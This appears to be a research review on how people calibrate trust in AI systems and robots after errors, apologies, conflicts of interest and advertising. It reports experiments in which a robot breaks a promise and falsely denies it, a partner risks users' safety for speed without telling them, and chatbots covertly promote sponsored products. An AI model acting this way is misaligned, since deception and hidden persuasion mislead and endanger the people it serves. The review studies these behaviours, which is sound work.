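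That overconfidence may partly reflect the choice of questions. Steyvers and colleagues deliberately included many on which the models had low confidence, so GPT-3.5 got only 55% right and PaLM2 only 50%. Participants may have had a reasonable idea of how these models perform on ordinary questions. But the choice of questions doesn't explain participants' low AUC, since the models' confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones much better on the same questions. Newer models make fewer mistakes, though the mistakes that remain may be no easier to spot.

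Even a user who could see a model's confidence would miss many errors, because that confidence can roughly match the model's overall accuracy without separating right answers from wrong ones. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reports that published AUC values, which measure this separation, mostly fall between 0.70 and 0.85 on realistic factual questions. In its example, a model that is wrong 25% of the time would have to withhold more than half of its right answers to reduce its error rate to 5%.

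### How trust changes after errors

An error should lower trust by an amount that depends on what the user expected and how often the system gets things right. When the error happens shouldn't matter much, unless the system is getting better or worse. In *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025) tested whether timing affects trust. They asked 364 people to imagine being military operators or social media moderators, and showed them an AI system classifying 14 images. The system made either no errors or a single false alarm, which was severe or minor and came first, last or at a random point.

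People trusted the system least when a severe error came last, rating it 2.72 out of 5 on average. When a minor error came last, the average was 3.35. In both cases the system had classified 13 of 14 images correctly. A severe error is a good reason to rely on a system less, because more is at stake, but the effect of timing is harder to justify. A late error might be the first sign that a system is getting worse, though one error is very weak evidence of that.

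The evidence for the timing effect is also fairly weak. Each of the 16 groups had only about 23 people, and the significant differences between individual groups were all in the military scenario. When Freel and colleagues left out the groups that saw no errors, the effect of timing was barely significant (p = 0.047), and the combined effect of timing and severity was no longer significant (p = 0.08). If the effect is real, a company could exploit it by arranging a demonstration so that it ends well, as Freel and colleagues point out.

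People also see changes in accuracy that haven't happened. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters*, report experiments with systems whose accuracy stayed constant. Participants thought a system that detected objects in images became less accurate over time, and that one that sorted texts by topic became more accurate. In Lee and See's terms, this is a failure of specificity over time.

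The object-detection experiment also suggests that correcting errors can lower trust. Participants who adjusted the boxes that the system drew around objects thought it was less accurate than those who only marked its classifications right or wrong. Telling participants that the system was learning from their feedback made no significant difference. Adjusting the words that the text system treated as relevant to a topic had no such effect. Honeycutt and colleagues had expected the two tasks to differ in this way, because a box is clearly right or wrong, whereas choosing relevant words is partly a matter of opinion.

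Outside the laboratory, many people say that errors haven't changed their trust. Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe surveyed 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, about their experiences with ChatGPT (*Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, 2025). Among those who used language models, 49% said that hallucinations had left their trust unchanged, 20% that their trust had fallen slightly, and 31% that it had fallen a lot. A few seem to have lost trust during the survey, when they saw an example of a hallucination.

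Ryser and colleagues interpret these answers as a sign that people calibrate their trust to the context. But they didn't measure how accurate ChatGPT was for each person, so they can't tell whose trust was well calibrated. Unchanged trust is reasonable for someone who already expected occasional errors, but not for someone who expected none.

About 11% of users said that they adjusted their trust to the situation. One reported trusting an answer completely if it was all right for it to be wrong, but only 70% to 80% if it had to be correct. This seems to confuse how likely an answer is to be right with how likely it needs to be right before the user acts without checking it. Only the second should change with how much depends on the answer.

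Ding and colleagues observed people's responses to errors more directly, though with only 15 participants. A hidden researcher sometimes made the chatbot's answers worse. In 16 of 25 such cases, the software's estimate of the user's trust didn't change. Experts and non-experts were equally unresponsive. The software based its estimate mainly on whether users accepted each answer, so it could have missed private doubts. The researchers also decided themselves how serious each flaw was, and some flaws may not have deserved much response.

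### Why one success misleads

If a system does a task correctly once, a user may assume it can do the task reliably. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested how often this assumption would be wrong by giving 18 AI models 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in families of four closely related versions.

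The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 86% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and related versions of each question. But they got at least one right answer in every family of related questions, so a user could have tried a model and seen it succeed even on a task where it was unreliable.

Random errors alone would produce much of this drop. If a model is right 97% of the time and its errors are random, it will get four answers in a row right about 89% of the time. People may still find this surprising, because most users who try the model once will see no error.

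One success should reassure a user only slightly. Suppose a model is always right on 86% of the question families and sometimes wrong on the other 14%. If it is right 97% of the time overall, it must answer about 79% of the questions in those unreliable families correctly. After one success, the probability that the user has chosen an unreliable family falls only from 14% to about 11%. After ten successes with different versions of the question, it falls to between 1% and 2%.

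These failure rates are probably higher than on most easy questions, because Kelly and colleagues chose questions that at least one model had already got wrong. A model's success on a difficult mathematics problem is little evidence that it can do a simple visual task such as counting mugs. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, so a user who checks what a model says about pictures will catch more errors than one who checks the same number of answers at random.

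### Which displays help

Telling users about a system's uncertainty or limits improves appropriate reliance only if it reduces their trust in wrong answers more than in right ones. Suppose a general warning makes the user in the first example more cautious about all advice. She now switches in 24 of the 40 cases where the AI is right and keeps her answer in 11 of the 20 where it is wrong. Her relative self-reliance rises from 40% to 55%, but her final score falls from 78% to 75% because the warning lowered her trust without helping her tell good advice from bad.

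In a second experiment with 179 participants, Steyvers and colleagues varied the wording and length of the models' explanations. People were less confident in an answer when the model wrote that it was "not sure", whether or not there was reason to doubt the answer. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

The researchers then simulated matching the wording to the model's confidence by keeping only the ratings where the two already matched. Both calibration and AUC improved for all three models. This is the best evidence here that a display can help people recognise errors, though no participant used a system whose wording always matched its confidence.

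But participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions didn't improve. When they rejected a model's answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. They had learned when to doubt the model but didn't know enough to choose a better answer. Matched wording might be more useful to someone who can look up the answer, ask an expert or put off the decision.

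Ventura and colleagues tested whether describing a system's limits in advance would help users calibrate their trust. One group received only basic information about the skin-lesion system. Another also saw examples of its predictions and learned that rotating, blurring or brightening an image could greatly change a prediction. The second group rated their trust in the predictions at 0.73 on average, compared with 0.67 for the first group. Learning about the system's limits didn't lower people's trust, and may have raised it.

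We can't be sure that the description of limits caused the difference, because the group that received it had also seen examples. A group that saw similar examples without the description did not give significantly different ratings. The effect on calibration appeared in only some comparisons with the system's actual performance, and only for ratings of individual predictions. Calibration didn't improve as people saw more cases.

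The set of 15 predictions that people saw explained about 31% of the variation in how well calibrated their trust ratings were, while the information they received beforehand explained about 3%. Ventura and colleagues think this shows that people noticed differences in the quality of the predictions. But some sets contained more correct predictions than others, so calibration would have varied between sets even if everyone had given every set the same rating. The set explained only about 6% of the variation in the ratings themselves, so the 31% figure may greatly overstate how much people noticed.

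Ding and colleagues' chatbot displayed a general warning whenever the software estimated that a user trusted it too much. The warning said the system could make mistakes and asked the user to verify the output. When it appeared alone, estimated trust didn't change in 21 of 26 cases. Adding an explanation sometimes made overtrust worse. A researcher had the chatbot provide extra context in four cases where users already trusted it too much, and trust rose in three of them. Correcting the chatbot's answers closed the gap more reliably, but by raising the chatbot's score rather than making users more cautious. The researcher chose when to intervene, so these few cases can't establish what caused the changes.

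None of these displays clearly improved people's final decisions. Asking users to commit to an answer first has better support, since Ventura and colleagues report that it can reduce over-reliance and improve the joint performance of people and AI. It works only when users know enough to have a first answer, and many people consult an assistant because they lack that knowledge.

Displays of confidence may also fail when the problem is an incentive. An assistant trained to recommend a sponsor's fund could be very confident in that recommendation, and matching its wording to its confidence would then make users trust the biased answers more. In the example with 20 sponsored questions, the user would learn more from a label on answers about the sponsor's products, along with the assistant's record on those questions.

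## How users react to mistakes, deliberate choices and breaches of principle

A user who gets bad investment advice from an AI assistant may react differently if the assistant misread the fees than if it chose a fund to benefit someone else. Researchers test this by staging a *trust violation*, in which someone fails the person relying on them. They vary the apparent cause but keep the harm the same. They often follow the violation with an attempt at *trust repair*, such as an apology, a denial or an explanation.

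### Why one dishonest act counts for more than one clumsy one

*I Don't Believe You* (Sebo, Krishnamurthi and Scassellati, 2019) describes a 2004 study in which Peter Kim and colleagues asked people to play a manager hiring an accountant. Participants watched a video of a job interview in which the candidate was accused of filing a client's taxes incorrectly. In one version the candidate hadn't known the relevant tax code, and in the other had done it on purpose. Some candidates apologised, accepted responsibility and promised not to do it again. Others denied responsibility and blamed office politics. Participants placed more trust in candidates who apologised when the accusation was ignorance, but in candidates who denied responsibility when it was dishonesty.

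The usual explanation is that people give more weight to good evidence when they judge competence and to bad evidence when they judge integrity. They still think highly of a mathematician who solved a very hard problem but later made a mistake in addition, whereas they remember that a student cheated in one exam, even if the student took many others honestly.

It can be sensible to lose more trust over one dishonest act than over one mistake. Suppose skilled advisers misread 5% of fee schedules and unskilled ones 20%, while honest advisers forge a signature on 0.1% of forms and dishonest ones on 10%. An unskilled adviser is then four times as likely as a skilled one to misread a given schedule, but a dishonest adviser is a hundred times as likely as an honest one to forge a given signature. If a client starts with a 10% suspicion that an adviser is unskilled and a 10% suspicion that the adviser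 is dishonest, one misread schedule raises the suspicion of incompetence to about 31%, and one forgery raises the suspicion of dishonesty to about 92%. A properly signed form only lowers the suspicion of dishonesty from 10% to about 9%, because even dishonest advisers sign most forms properly.

The asymmetry between mistakes and breaches of principle depends on how often competent or honest people commit them. A surgeon who operates on the wrong leg has made only one mistake, but it is revealing because good surgeons almost never make it. A forgery reveals less about an adviser if most people would have committed it under the same threat.

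An apology confirms that the candidate did what they were accused of. That does little harm if it was a slip, and the promise to do better is believable, but confirming a fraud removes any doubt that might have protected the candidate. Denial preserves that doubt, but it is poor evidence of innocence because guilty people have at least as much reason to deny a fraud as innocent ones. Kim and colleagues also found that if the denial later turned out to be a lie, people trusted the candidate even less than one who had apologised for the fraud.

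### A robot that breaks its promise

Sebo and colleagues adapted this design for a robot. They recruited 82 people, aged 18 to 32, from Yale University and the surrounding town to play ten rounds of a shooting game against a small humanoid robot called Echo. Before the third round, Echo promised not to use a power that would freeze the participant's spaceship for 15 seconds, and then used it. About half the participants heard Echo say "Oh no! I hit the wrong button!", while the others heard "Yes! You're immobilized!" After the round, Echo either apologised or denied having pressed the button.

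In the next round, participants could freeze Echo's spaceship in return or use a different power that was worth more points.

| What Echo said at first | Froze Echo after an apology | Froze Echo after a denial |
|---|---|---|
| It had hit the wrong button | 14% | 29% |
| It was pleased to have frozen the participant | 30% | 60% |

Freezing Echo earned participants 58 points on average, compared with 90 for the other power, so those who retaliated usually scored lower as a result. The apparent motive mattered at first but no longer made a significant difference by the second and third opportunities.

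In a questionnaire after the game, participants who had seen an apparent mistake reported more trust if Echo had apologised than if it had denied responsibility (3.54 against 2.73 on a scale from 1 to 7, a difference of 0.89 standard deviations). After an apparently deliberate breach, trust was slightly higher if Echo had denied responsibility, as in the experiment with accountants, but that difference could easily be chance. So the participants who retaliated most, those who heard Echo gloat and deny responsibility, didn't report the lowest trust.

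Sebo and colleagues suggest that participants retaliated as a gut reaction but judged Echo more calmly in the questionnaire. Echo also had time to improve its reputation, because it chose the harmless power in the eighth round. And the apology may have drawn attention to the broken promise. Participants who heard Echo gloat and then apologise agreed more strongly that it had lied to them than those who heard it gloat and then deny it (6.50 against 5.05 out of 7), even though the denial was a second falsehood.

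Twenty participants said they had made a promise of their own, not to freeze Echo. Of these, 90% never froze it, compared with about 52% of the rest. Those who promised also trusted Echo more afterwards. People who readily make promises to robots may already be more trusting, so the experiment doesn't show that promising caused either result.

### Equal losses from different causes

Echo's breach of its promise could suggest either ill will or a lack of integrity. Alarcon, Hamdan and colleagues (2022), in *Trust Violations in Human-Human and Human-Robot Interactions*, separated the two. They gave each of 44 adults $50 to lend, in five rounds, to a "runner" who collected boxes in a virtual maze and sent money back. Participants believed the runner was either a person in another room or a robot on the desk beside them, but the runs were recordings. In the third and fourth rounds the runner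 let them down in one of three ways:

- *Ability.* The runner bumped into buildings and searched places where there were no boxes.
- *Benevolence.* The runner mostly collected red boxes, whose earnings couldn't go to the participant.
- *Integrity.* The runner collected as many boxes as before but sent back less than promised.

The runner returned the same amount in all three cases. Ratings of the runner's ability fell most after clumsy running. The kind of violation accounted for 17% of the variation in how ability ratings changed over the rounds, once other effects were set aside. Ratings of benevolence and integrity also fell, as did the amounts participants lent, but these declines were similar whatever the runner had done.

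This result is too narrow to show that ability matters most to trust. Participants predictably rated a runner who bumped into walls as less able but, more surprisingly, they lowered their benevolence ratings no more for a selfish runner than for a clumsy one. They may have been annoyed about the money and marked the runner down on everything. Or the experiment may have been too small to detect the difference, since each kind of violation had only about 15 participants. A simple comparison of two groups that size can reliably detect only differences of about one standard deviation or more. Alarcon and colleagues acknowledge that their sample was too small.

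Human and robot runners got similar ratings overall, but after the violations participants lent more to the robot. Other experiments from the same US Air Force laboratory found that ratings of humans and robots did differ. Alarcon (2021), in *Automation Biases in Human-Robot Trust Interactions*, summarises a programme with 204 participants in person and 953 online. In one in-person experiment, the robot lost more trust than the human after violations of ability and benevolence, but not of integrity. In an online version, the human lost more trust overall. Alarcon suggests that the integrity violation produced no such difference because participants saw less money come back without learning why, so they had nothing to apply their assumptions about robots to.

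A further experiment by Alarcon and others in 2024 found a third pattern, according to a later paper by Kox and colleagues. People judged a robot more harshly than a human for a failure of ability, and a human more harshly for failures of benevolence or integrity. This fits the idea that we expect machines to work and people to mean well. But given the other results, users may not always be less forgiving of a machine's mistakes.

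### Unfair bias in choosing job applicants

A biased shortlist breaches a principle even if the manager who receives it loses no money. *Trust in hybrid human‐automated decision‐support* (2023) describes two experiments, with 170 and 154 participants, on choosing staff and awarding bonuses. It reports that people trusted fully automated decisions less than human ones. But when some participants saw a selection made up mostly of men, their reaction didn't depend on whether a person, an automated system or both together had made it.

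An earlier online experiment in Germany did find a difference between reactions to a human and to a system. Its 121 participants, mostly psychology students, judged shortlists of job applicants over 12 rounds, after the company told them that diversity was one of its goals. The shortlists in rounds five to eight were mostly male, and participants then received an apology saying that the problem was solved. Those who believed a human colleague had drawn up the shortlists lowered their trustworthiness ratings more after the bias, and raised them more after the apology, than those who believed a system had.

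However, participants made similar decisions about the human colleague's shortlists and the system's. They accepted 73% of the colleague's shortlists before the bias, 27% during it and 73% afterwards, compared with 69%, 28% and 69% of the system's. We can't credit the apology with the recovery, because the shortlists became balanced again at the same time. A manager who ignored the apology and judged each list on its merits would have behaved in much the same way.

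At the start, participants had rated the system as less able than the human colleague but also less biased. They may have continued to think it less biased because a machine seems unable to intend discrimination. This reasoning is a mistake when deciding whether to use the next shortlist, because a system that has repeatedly favoured men is biased in the sense that matters to the women it leaves out, whatever its developer intended. Intention matters more when deciding whom to blame.

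### A weak sensor or a faster route

Selfish robots are strange test cases because robots have no use for money. Kox, Hennekens and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice*, used a more realistic conflict between speed and safety. In their study, 44 students, nearly all Dutch, carried out two simulated military missions on a computer, following a partner that could detect explosives. The partner was a human soldier for half the participants and a four-legged robot for the others, but a researcher controlled both.

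During each mission an explosion a few metres ahead startled the participant but did no harm, and a little later the partner explained what had happened. In one mission the partner admitted giving bad advice and said, "My sensor was too weak to detect the explosive." In the other it said it had advised the quickest route because they were losing time. Both times it acknowledged that it had exposed the participant to danger.

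Participants rated the partner from 1 to 5 before the explosion, just after it, and again after the explanation.

| Explanation and quality rated | Before the explosion | After the explosion | After the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error: ability | 4.0 | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| Error: benevolence | 3.8 | 3.1 | 3.8 |
| Error: integrity | 3.9 | 3.0 | 3.8 |
| Choice: ability | 4.2 | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| Choice: benevolence | 4.0 | 3.2 | 2.7 |
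| Choice: integrity | 4.1 | 3.1 | 3.2 |

Ratings of the partner's ability, benevolence and integrity all rose after it blamed its sensor, and benevolence and integrity returned almost to where they had started. After the partner said it had chosen speed, only ability recovered significantly. Integrity stayed about the same and benevolence fell further. This difference in how the ratings changed accounted for about 17% of the relevant variation. Participants also liked the partner much less when it had made a choice, but they weren't significantly less willing to take it on another mission.

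Kox and colleagues had expected a confession of weakness to do little for perceived ability, but perceived ability recovered. They offer two reasons. The partner's admission may have worked as an apology and suggested that it understood what had gone wrong. Some participants also blamed the sensor rather than the partner, and one wrote that the human partner had "trusted his device". Blaming the sensor makes sense for a soldier with faulty equipment, but a robot's sensors are part of the robot. Anyone who follows the robot depends on its sensors, just as anyone who takes an assistant's advice depends on the data behind it.

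The weak sensor is an incapacity, in the terms used for the financial adviser. The partner's choice of the fast route is harder to classify. Nobody paid it to take that route, and it was trying to make the mission succeed. It also cited time pressure, but participants evidently didn't accept that as a full excuse. The partner had known about the danger and decided for them that the risk was worth taking. It hadn't told them beforehand that it would put speed before their safety, and Kox and colleagues think this may be partly why its perceived integrity didn't recover.

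It is unclear whether either explanation repaired trust, because every group received one. Some of the recovery could reflect participants calming down after the explosion. That can't account for the difference between the two explanations, but an admission of failure might, since only the partner with the weak sensor said that it had failed. To separate the effect of the cause from that of the apology, researchers could add a partner that expresses regret for choosing the fast route and another that reports a sensor fault without admitting failure.

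The participants were also students with no experience of military missions. Soldiers might find it more reasonable to accept some danger in exchange for speed. Because the study had only 44 people, Kox and colleagues advise caution about the interaction between explanation, time and the quality being rated.

### Does ability or intention matter more?

Alarcon's experiments suggest that people react most strongly to failures of ability, while Kox and colleagues conclude that trust is harder to repair after a deliberate choice. These claims are compatible because the first concerns the initial damage to trust and the second its recovery. Just after the explosion in the military missions, ability ratings also fell the most, by 1.8 points on average, compared with 0.8 for benevolence and 0.9 for integrity. At that point participants knew only that a partner whose job was to find explosives had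 led them towards one, and their judgements diverged once they heard the reason.

The tasks also differed in how easily participants could tell why an agent acted as it did. Participants watching the maze could see a runner hit a wall, but they had to infer selfishness from the colours of the boxes and were given no explanation for the missing money. The partner in the military missions stated its priorities outright. If an assistant favours a sponsor without saying so, its users are in a position closer to that of the people watching the maze. They may blame its bad advice on incompetence, or trust it less without knowing why.

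The studies also used different measures. Alarcon and colleagues measured whether participants lent less money, and the kind of violation made no difference. Kox and colleagues told participants to stay close to their partner whatever they thought of it, so their experiment can't show whether people who doubt a partner's benevolence would stop following it.

Neither paper reports how many participants thought the robot could have done otherwise, or whether they blamed the robot or its designers. A low benevolence rating could mean that participants thought the robot didn't care about them, or that they thought its designers had given it the wrong priorities. Alarcon and colleagues concede that a robot keeping money may have confused people. A robot choosing between a fast route and a safe one is more believable, since navigation software makes that choice every day.

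Kox and colleagues expected people to judge humans and robots differently, because César Hidalgo and colleagues had concluded that people judge humans mainly by their intentions and machines mainly by their results. In the military missions, people judged both by their apparent intentions. But both partners were characters on a screen who couldn't hold a conversation, and participants rated the human partner only 2.7 out of 5 for human-likeness, compared with 2.2 for the robot. The difference in how people judged humans and robots might have been larger with a real soldier and a real robot.

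### Blaming the system or something outside it

An apology usually includes an *internal attribution*, which blames the one apologising, or an *external attribution*, which blames something else. Studies disagree about which works better for machines, and about whether apologies work at all. Esterwood and Robert (2022), in *Having The Right Attitude*, count three studies in which robots' apologies repaired trust, three in which they didn't, and one in which an apology made things worse.

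Some evidence favours accepting blame for mistakes. In an online experiment with 37 people, *Owning Mistakes Sincerely* found that AI agents that apologised sincerely and took responsibility seemed more intelligent and likeable than agents that blamed others. *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026) reviews earlier experiments and describes apologies in which the robot blames itself as a fairly reliable choice. It adds that a denial can be worse than saying nothing.

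Other experiments suggest the opposite. In *When Robots Say No* (2025), Bai and Chen found that a robot in a navigation task regained the most trust when it blamed external factors and the least when it attributed its failure to a lack of integrity. *Apologizing artificial intelligence*, by the consultancy OwnYourAI, summarises two experiments in which participants estimated weights (an objective task) or rated attractiveness (a subjective one) with advice from an AI or a human expert. The adviser made a large error after several accurate estimates. The experiments measured reliance as "weight of advice", or how far people move their own estimate towards the adviser's. After the error and an apology, it fell by 0.45 for the AI and 0.34 for the human.

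A simple apology from the AI restored neither reliance nor confidence. In the objective task, an apology that blamed something external restored more reliance than one that admitted a limitation of the AI. OwnYourAI suggests this is because people assume an AI's competence is fixed. An AI that admits a weakness may then seem likely to fail again, because users don't expect it to work on the weakness as a person might.

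The two apologies, however, described fairly similar causes. In the internal version, the tool didn't yet support certain features of the image. In the external version, the information fed into the AI hadn't included similar images. If the developers never gave the AI similar images, it will probably get the next one wrong too, so this external cause gives users little reason to rely on the AI more. A dirty camera lens would be a better example of an external cause, because someone can clean it.

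These experiments also measure different things, since people may like an agent that accepts the blame and still be reluctant to use its next estimate. TU Dortmund found a similar gap in an experiment with 261 people using conversational agents that had failed. Human-like repair strategies and explanations of how the system worked restored stated trust about equally well, but significantly more people kept using the agents that gave explanations.

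In *Who's Sorry Now*, Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues (2025) asked 162 people to compare three kinds of chatbot apology: routine, purely empathic and explanatory. Participants generally preferred apologies that explained the error, but when the error involved bias they sometimes preferred empathy. Someone insulted by a biased answer may hear an explanation as an excuse.

On Ryan's view, a chatbot can't really accept responsibility, so it can't really apologise. But it can still correct the error, which is the useful part of an apology. *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (2026) compared a chatbot's correction of its own error with corrections from other sources. Both changed people's beliefs equally well, but only self-correction preserved the chatbot's credibility, and even then some participants trusted it less than before the error. Some extra trust in a chatbot that corrects itself seems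 reasonable, since a system that catches one of its own errors may catch others, though how much it deserves depends on how many it misses.

### Does repair make trust more accurate?

Most of this research counts a repair as successful if trust goes up, but trust should go up only if it had fallen too far. Suppose two robots each make an error, and their users' trust falls to 50%. Robot A is right 90% of the time and robot B 60%. If the same apology raises trust in both robots to 90%, it helps robot A's users but misleads robot B's.

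| | Actual accuracy | Trust after the error | Trust after the same apology | Trust after an informative explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot A | 90% | 50% | 75% | 85% |
| Robot B | 60% | 50% | 75% | 60% |

The apology reduces the average mismatch from 25 points to 15, but B's users now trust it too much, and nobody has learned which robot is better. In Lee and See's terms, resolution is as poor as before. An informative explanation would have to change trust in each robot by a different amount, as in the last column.

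By this standard, the participants in the military missions reacted better to the choice than to the weak sensor. A partner that puts speed before their safety may do so again whenever time is short, so they had good reason to think it less benevolent. But a sensor too weak to detect one explosive will probably miss others like it. Learning about the sensor gave participants reason to think better of the partner's intentions, and perhaps to rule out worse kinds of incompetence, but no reason to expect the partner to detect the next explosive.

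Siddharth Mehrotra and colleagues tested more directly how raising trust differs from making it appropriate. In their experiment, 160 people estimated the calories in plates of food with the help of an AI agent. The agent's explanations expressed integrity by being honest about its abilities, being transparent about how it reached its decisions, or pointing out possible biases in its data or algorithm. Trust built up and recovered best with the honest explanations, but it was appropriate most often when the agent pointed out possible biases.

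Users can judge an apology better after repeated failures, because they can see whether anything has changed. According to *WSM-Aware HRI*, apologies, explanations and promises do less to restore perceived ability and integrity as violations accumulate, and a broken promise to do better lowers trust more sharply than a failure after a simpler repair. This reaction is roughly right, because a promise that a fault won't recur is a prediction, and a second failure is evidence against the promise as well as the system.

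A user who has seen only one failure has to take the explanation for it on trust, so a dishonest company could present a deliberate choice as a mistake. If the partner that chose the fast route had blamed its sensor, its benevolence rating would presumably have been nearer 3.8 than 2.7. Sebo and colleagues warn that passing off a breach of integrity as a mistake could mislead people about what a robot can do and what it intends. To test whether users can avoid being misled, researchers could have the partner give a true explanation to some participants and a false one to others, and let everyone inspect the sensor's log before deciding whether to follow the partner again.

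## What users do when an AI system has a motive to mislead them

In the military missions, the partner told participants why it had led them into danger. A company that makes money from its assistant's advice may not tell users so, or may say so only in a label. The first experiments on how people react to such motives used human advisers.

### When human advisers disclose a conflict of interest

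An adviser has a conflict of interest when her own interests differ from her duty to her client. *The Limits of Transparency* (Loewenstein, Cain and Sah) observes that virtually every policy on these conflicts includes disclosure, which should allow clients to discount biased advice. But *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) found that disclosure can lead advisers to exaggerate more, while clients still discount the advice too little.

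Cain's dissertation of the same name describes the experiment in full. The 147 participants were Carnegie Mellon University students who acted as either advisers or estimators. Estimators had to guess how much money was in each of six jars of coins. Advisers examined each jar closely and knew that it held between $10 and $30. Estimators read an adviser's suggestion and then saw the jar for about ten seconds from three feet away.

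Estimators always earned more for accurate guesses. Some advisers did too, but others earned more if the estimator guessed too high. In one group, estimators saw a note in large bold type about this conflict. Advisers also recorded private estimates and earned a bonus for accuracy.

| Average | Adviser paid for accuracy | Adviser paid for high guesses, not disclosed | Adviser paid for high guesses, disclosed |
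|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |

Disclosure more than doubled how much advisers exaggerated, from $3.32 to $7.10. Cain suggests that advisers may have exaggerated more because they expected people to discount their advice, or because they felt less guilty about misleading someone who had been warned. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011) examined both explanations in later experiments in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*.

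The jars were a flawed test of discounting because people tended to underestimate their value, which averaged $18.16. Estimators who discounted an inflated suggestion could therefore end up further from the truth. With disclosure, the average guess was almost exactly right, but individual guesses were further off than without it.

A second experiment, with 261 people, avoided this problem by using the sale prices of four houses in Pittsburgh. Each estimator kept the same adviser for all four, and advisers wrote out the disclosure by hand. The houses had sold for about $190,000 on average. Disclosing the conflict raised the advisers' average suggestion from about $236,000 to $255,000. Estimators discounted the advice more after disclosure, by about $26,000 instead of $11,000, but their earnings still fell from $1.37 to $0.87 per house.

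If advisers hadn't responded to the disclosure, the larger discount would have lowered the average guess from about $221,000 to $211,000. The disclosure therefore made estimators more careful, and the harm came from the advisers' response. A chatbot needn't respond to a label this way unless its developer trains or instructs it to push users harder.

Cain also describes a test of whether people can ignore a suggestion once they know its purpose. In it, 112 students estimated quantities such as the population of the United States after seeing a figure that was 50% too high or too low. Some learned that the figure came from someone trying to push their answer up or down. The warning made no significant difference to their answers.

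Other experiments have found that disclosure helps, but Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, argue that these experiments often make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, used coin jars again to study advisers who had reputations to protect. They conclude that compulsory disclosure can make matters worse and may be unnecessary where advisers compete for clients.

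### Advertising in chatbots

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States in February 2026. At first they appeared below the answer with a "sponsored" label, according to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Begins Testing Ads In ChatGPT For Free And Go Users*. The company promised that ads wouldn't affect answers or appear in conversations about health or politics. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had called the combination of ads and AI "uniquely unsettling" in 2024.

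By October, ChatGPT ads had spread to 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers had used them, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. Only users of the free plan and the cheapest paid plan see them. Financial firms accounted for 13% of American spending on ChatGPT ads in September, up from 2% in April, according to Digiday's *Six thousand brands later, ChatGPT ads still have a conversion problem* (2026). Search Engine Journal's *Ads In Google AI Answers Concentrate In Apparel & Electronics* reports that Google also places ads in its AI answers.

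The label on ChatGPT ads has become harder to see. The ads used to appear in a shaded box with "sponsored" at the top, but the new format has no box and puts the label off to the side, according to AdExchanger's *ChatGPT Ads Is Expanding To New Markets And Exploring New Ad Formats*. OpenAI says its ads are still distinct from ChatGPT's answers. CNA's *OpenAI expands ChatGPT ads to 26 more countries* reports that the company is now testing agents sponsored by businesses. If these agents go into wider use, OpenAI's claim may become harder to defend.

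People who click on ads in ChatGPT seldom buy anything. Medianews' *Reklama w ChatGPT daje sklepom w USA o 64 proc. mniej przychodu* (2026) reports research by Maximilian Kaiser and Christian Schulze on 102 online shops. Among American visitors, 0.37% of visits from ChatGPT ads ended in a purchase, compared with 1.17% of visits from Google search ads. This may be because users are wary of the ads, or because they are earlier in deciding what to buy.

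An ad that changes the answer would be more worrying than one that appears below it. HealthDay's *AI Health Advice Can Be Influenced By Drug Advertising, Study Warns* (2026) describes a test of 12 models on 33 medical scenarios. When researchers placed a labelled drug ad just before the case, the models chose the advertised drug 48% of the time, compared with 35% without the ad. They mentioned the ad in only 30% of their answers. The result shows why it matters to keep ads separate from answers, but it doesn't show that ads affect ChatGPT's answers, because the researchers put the ad where the models could read it.

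### Sponsored recommendations

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) tested what users do when a system's recommendations favour a sponsor. They asked 2,012 frequent e-book readers to choose a book from a catalogue of real titles, a fifth of which they had randomly marked as sponsored. Some participants used a search page and others talked to a chatbot. Afterwards, the participants said whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, which books the system had promoted.

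| How the system promoted sponsored books | Participants who chose one | Accuracy in identifying promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page that listed them near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that showed them first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot that tried to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot that tried to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% | 9.5% |

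Accuracy was low mainly because people who noticed no bias scored zero. Only 22% of those who talked to the openly persuasive chatbot noticed any bias, but those who did usually identified the right books. The chatbot that hid its intentions was less persuasive, but its users still chose a sponsored book nearly twice as often as people who used the search page.

The labels helped people identify promoted books but hardly changed what they chose. The fall of 5.7 percentage points could be due to chance. The data are compatible with a fall of up to about 12 points, but even that would have left most of the chatbot's influence intact.

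Participants could then exchange their book for $1. Between 30% and 39% kept it, with no significant differences between the groups. When the researchers revealed which books were sponsored and offered the exchange again, the share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points in each group that had talked to a persuasive chatbot. These groups included the one that had seen the labels, so some of its members apparently hadn't absorbed them.

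Keeping a sponsored book isn't necessarily a sign of misplaced trust, because Salvi and colleagues chose the sponsored books at random, so they were no worse than the others on average. Following an assistant's advice does more harm when the user buys something like an overpriced fund.

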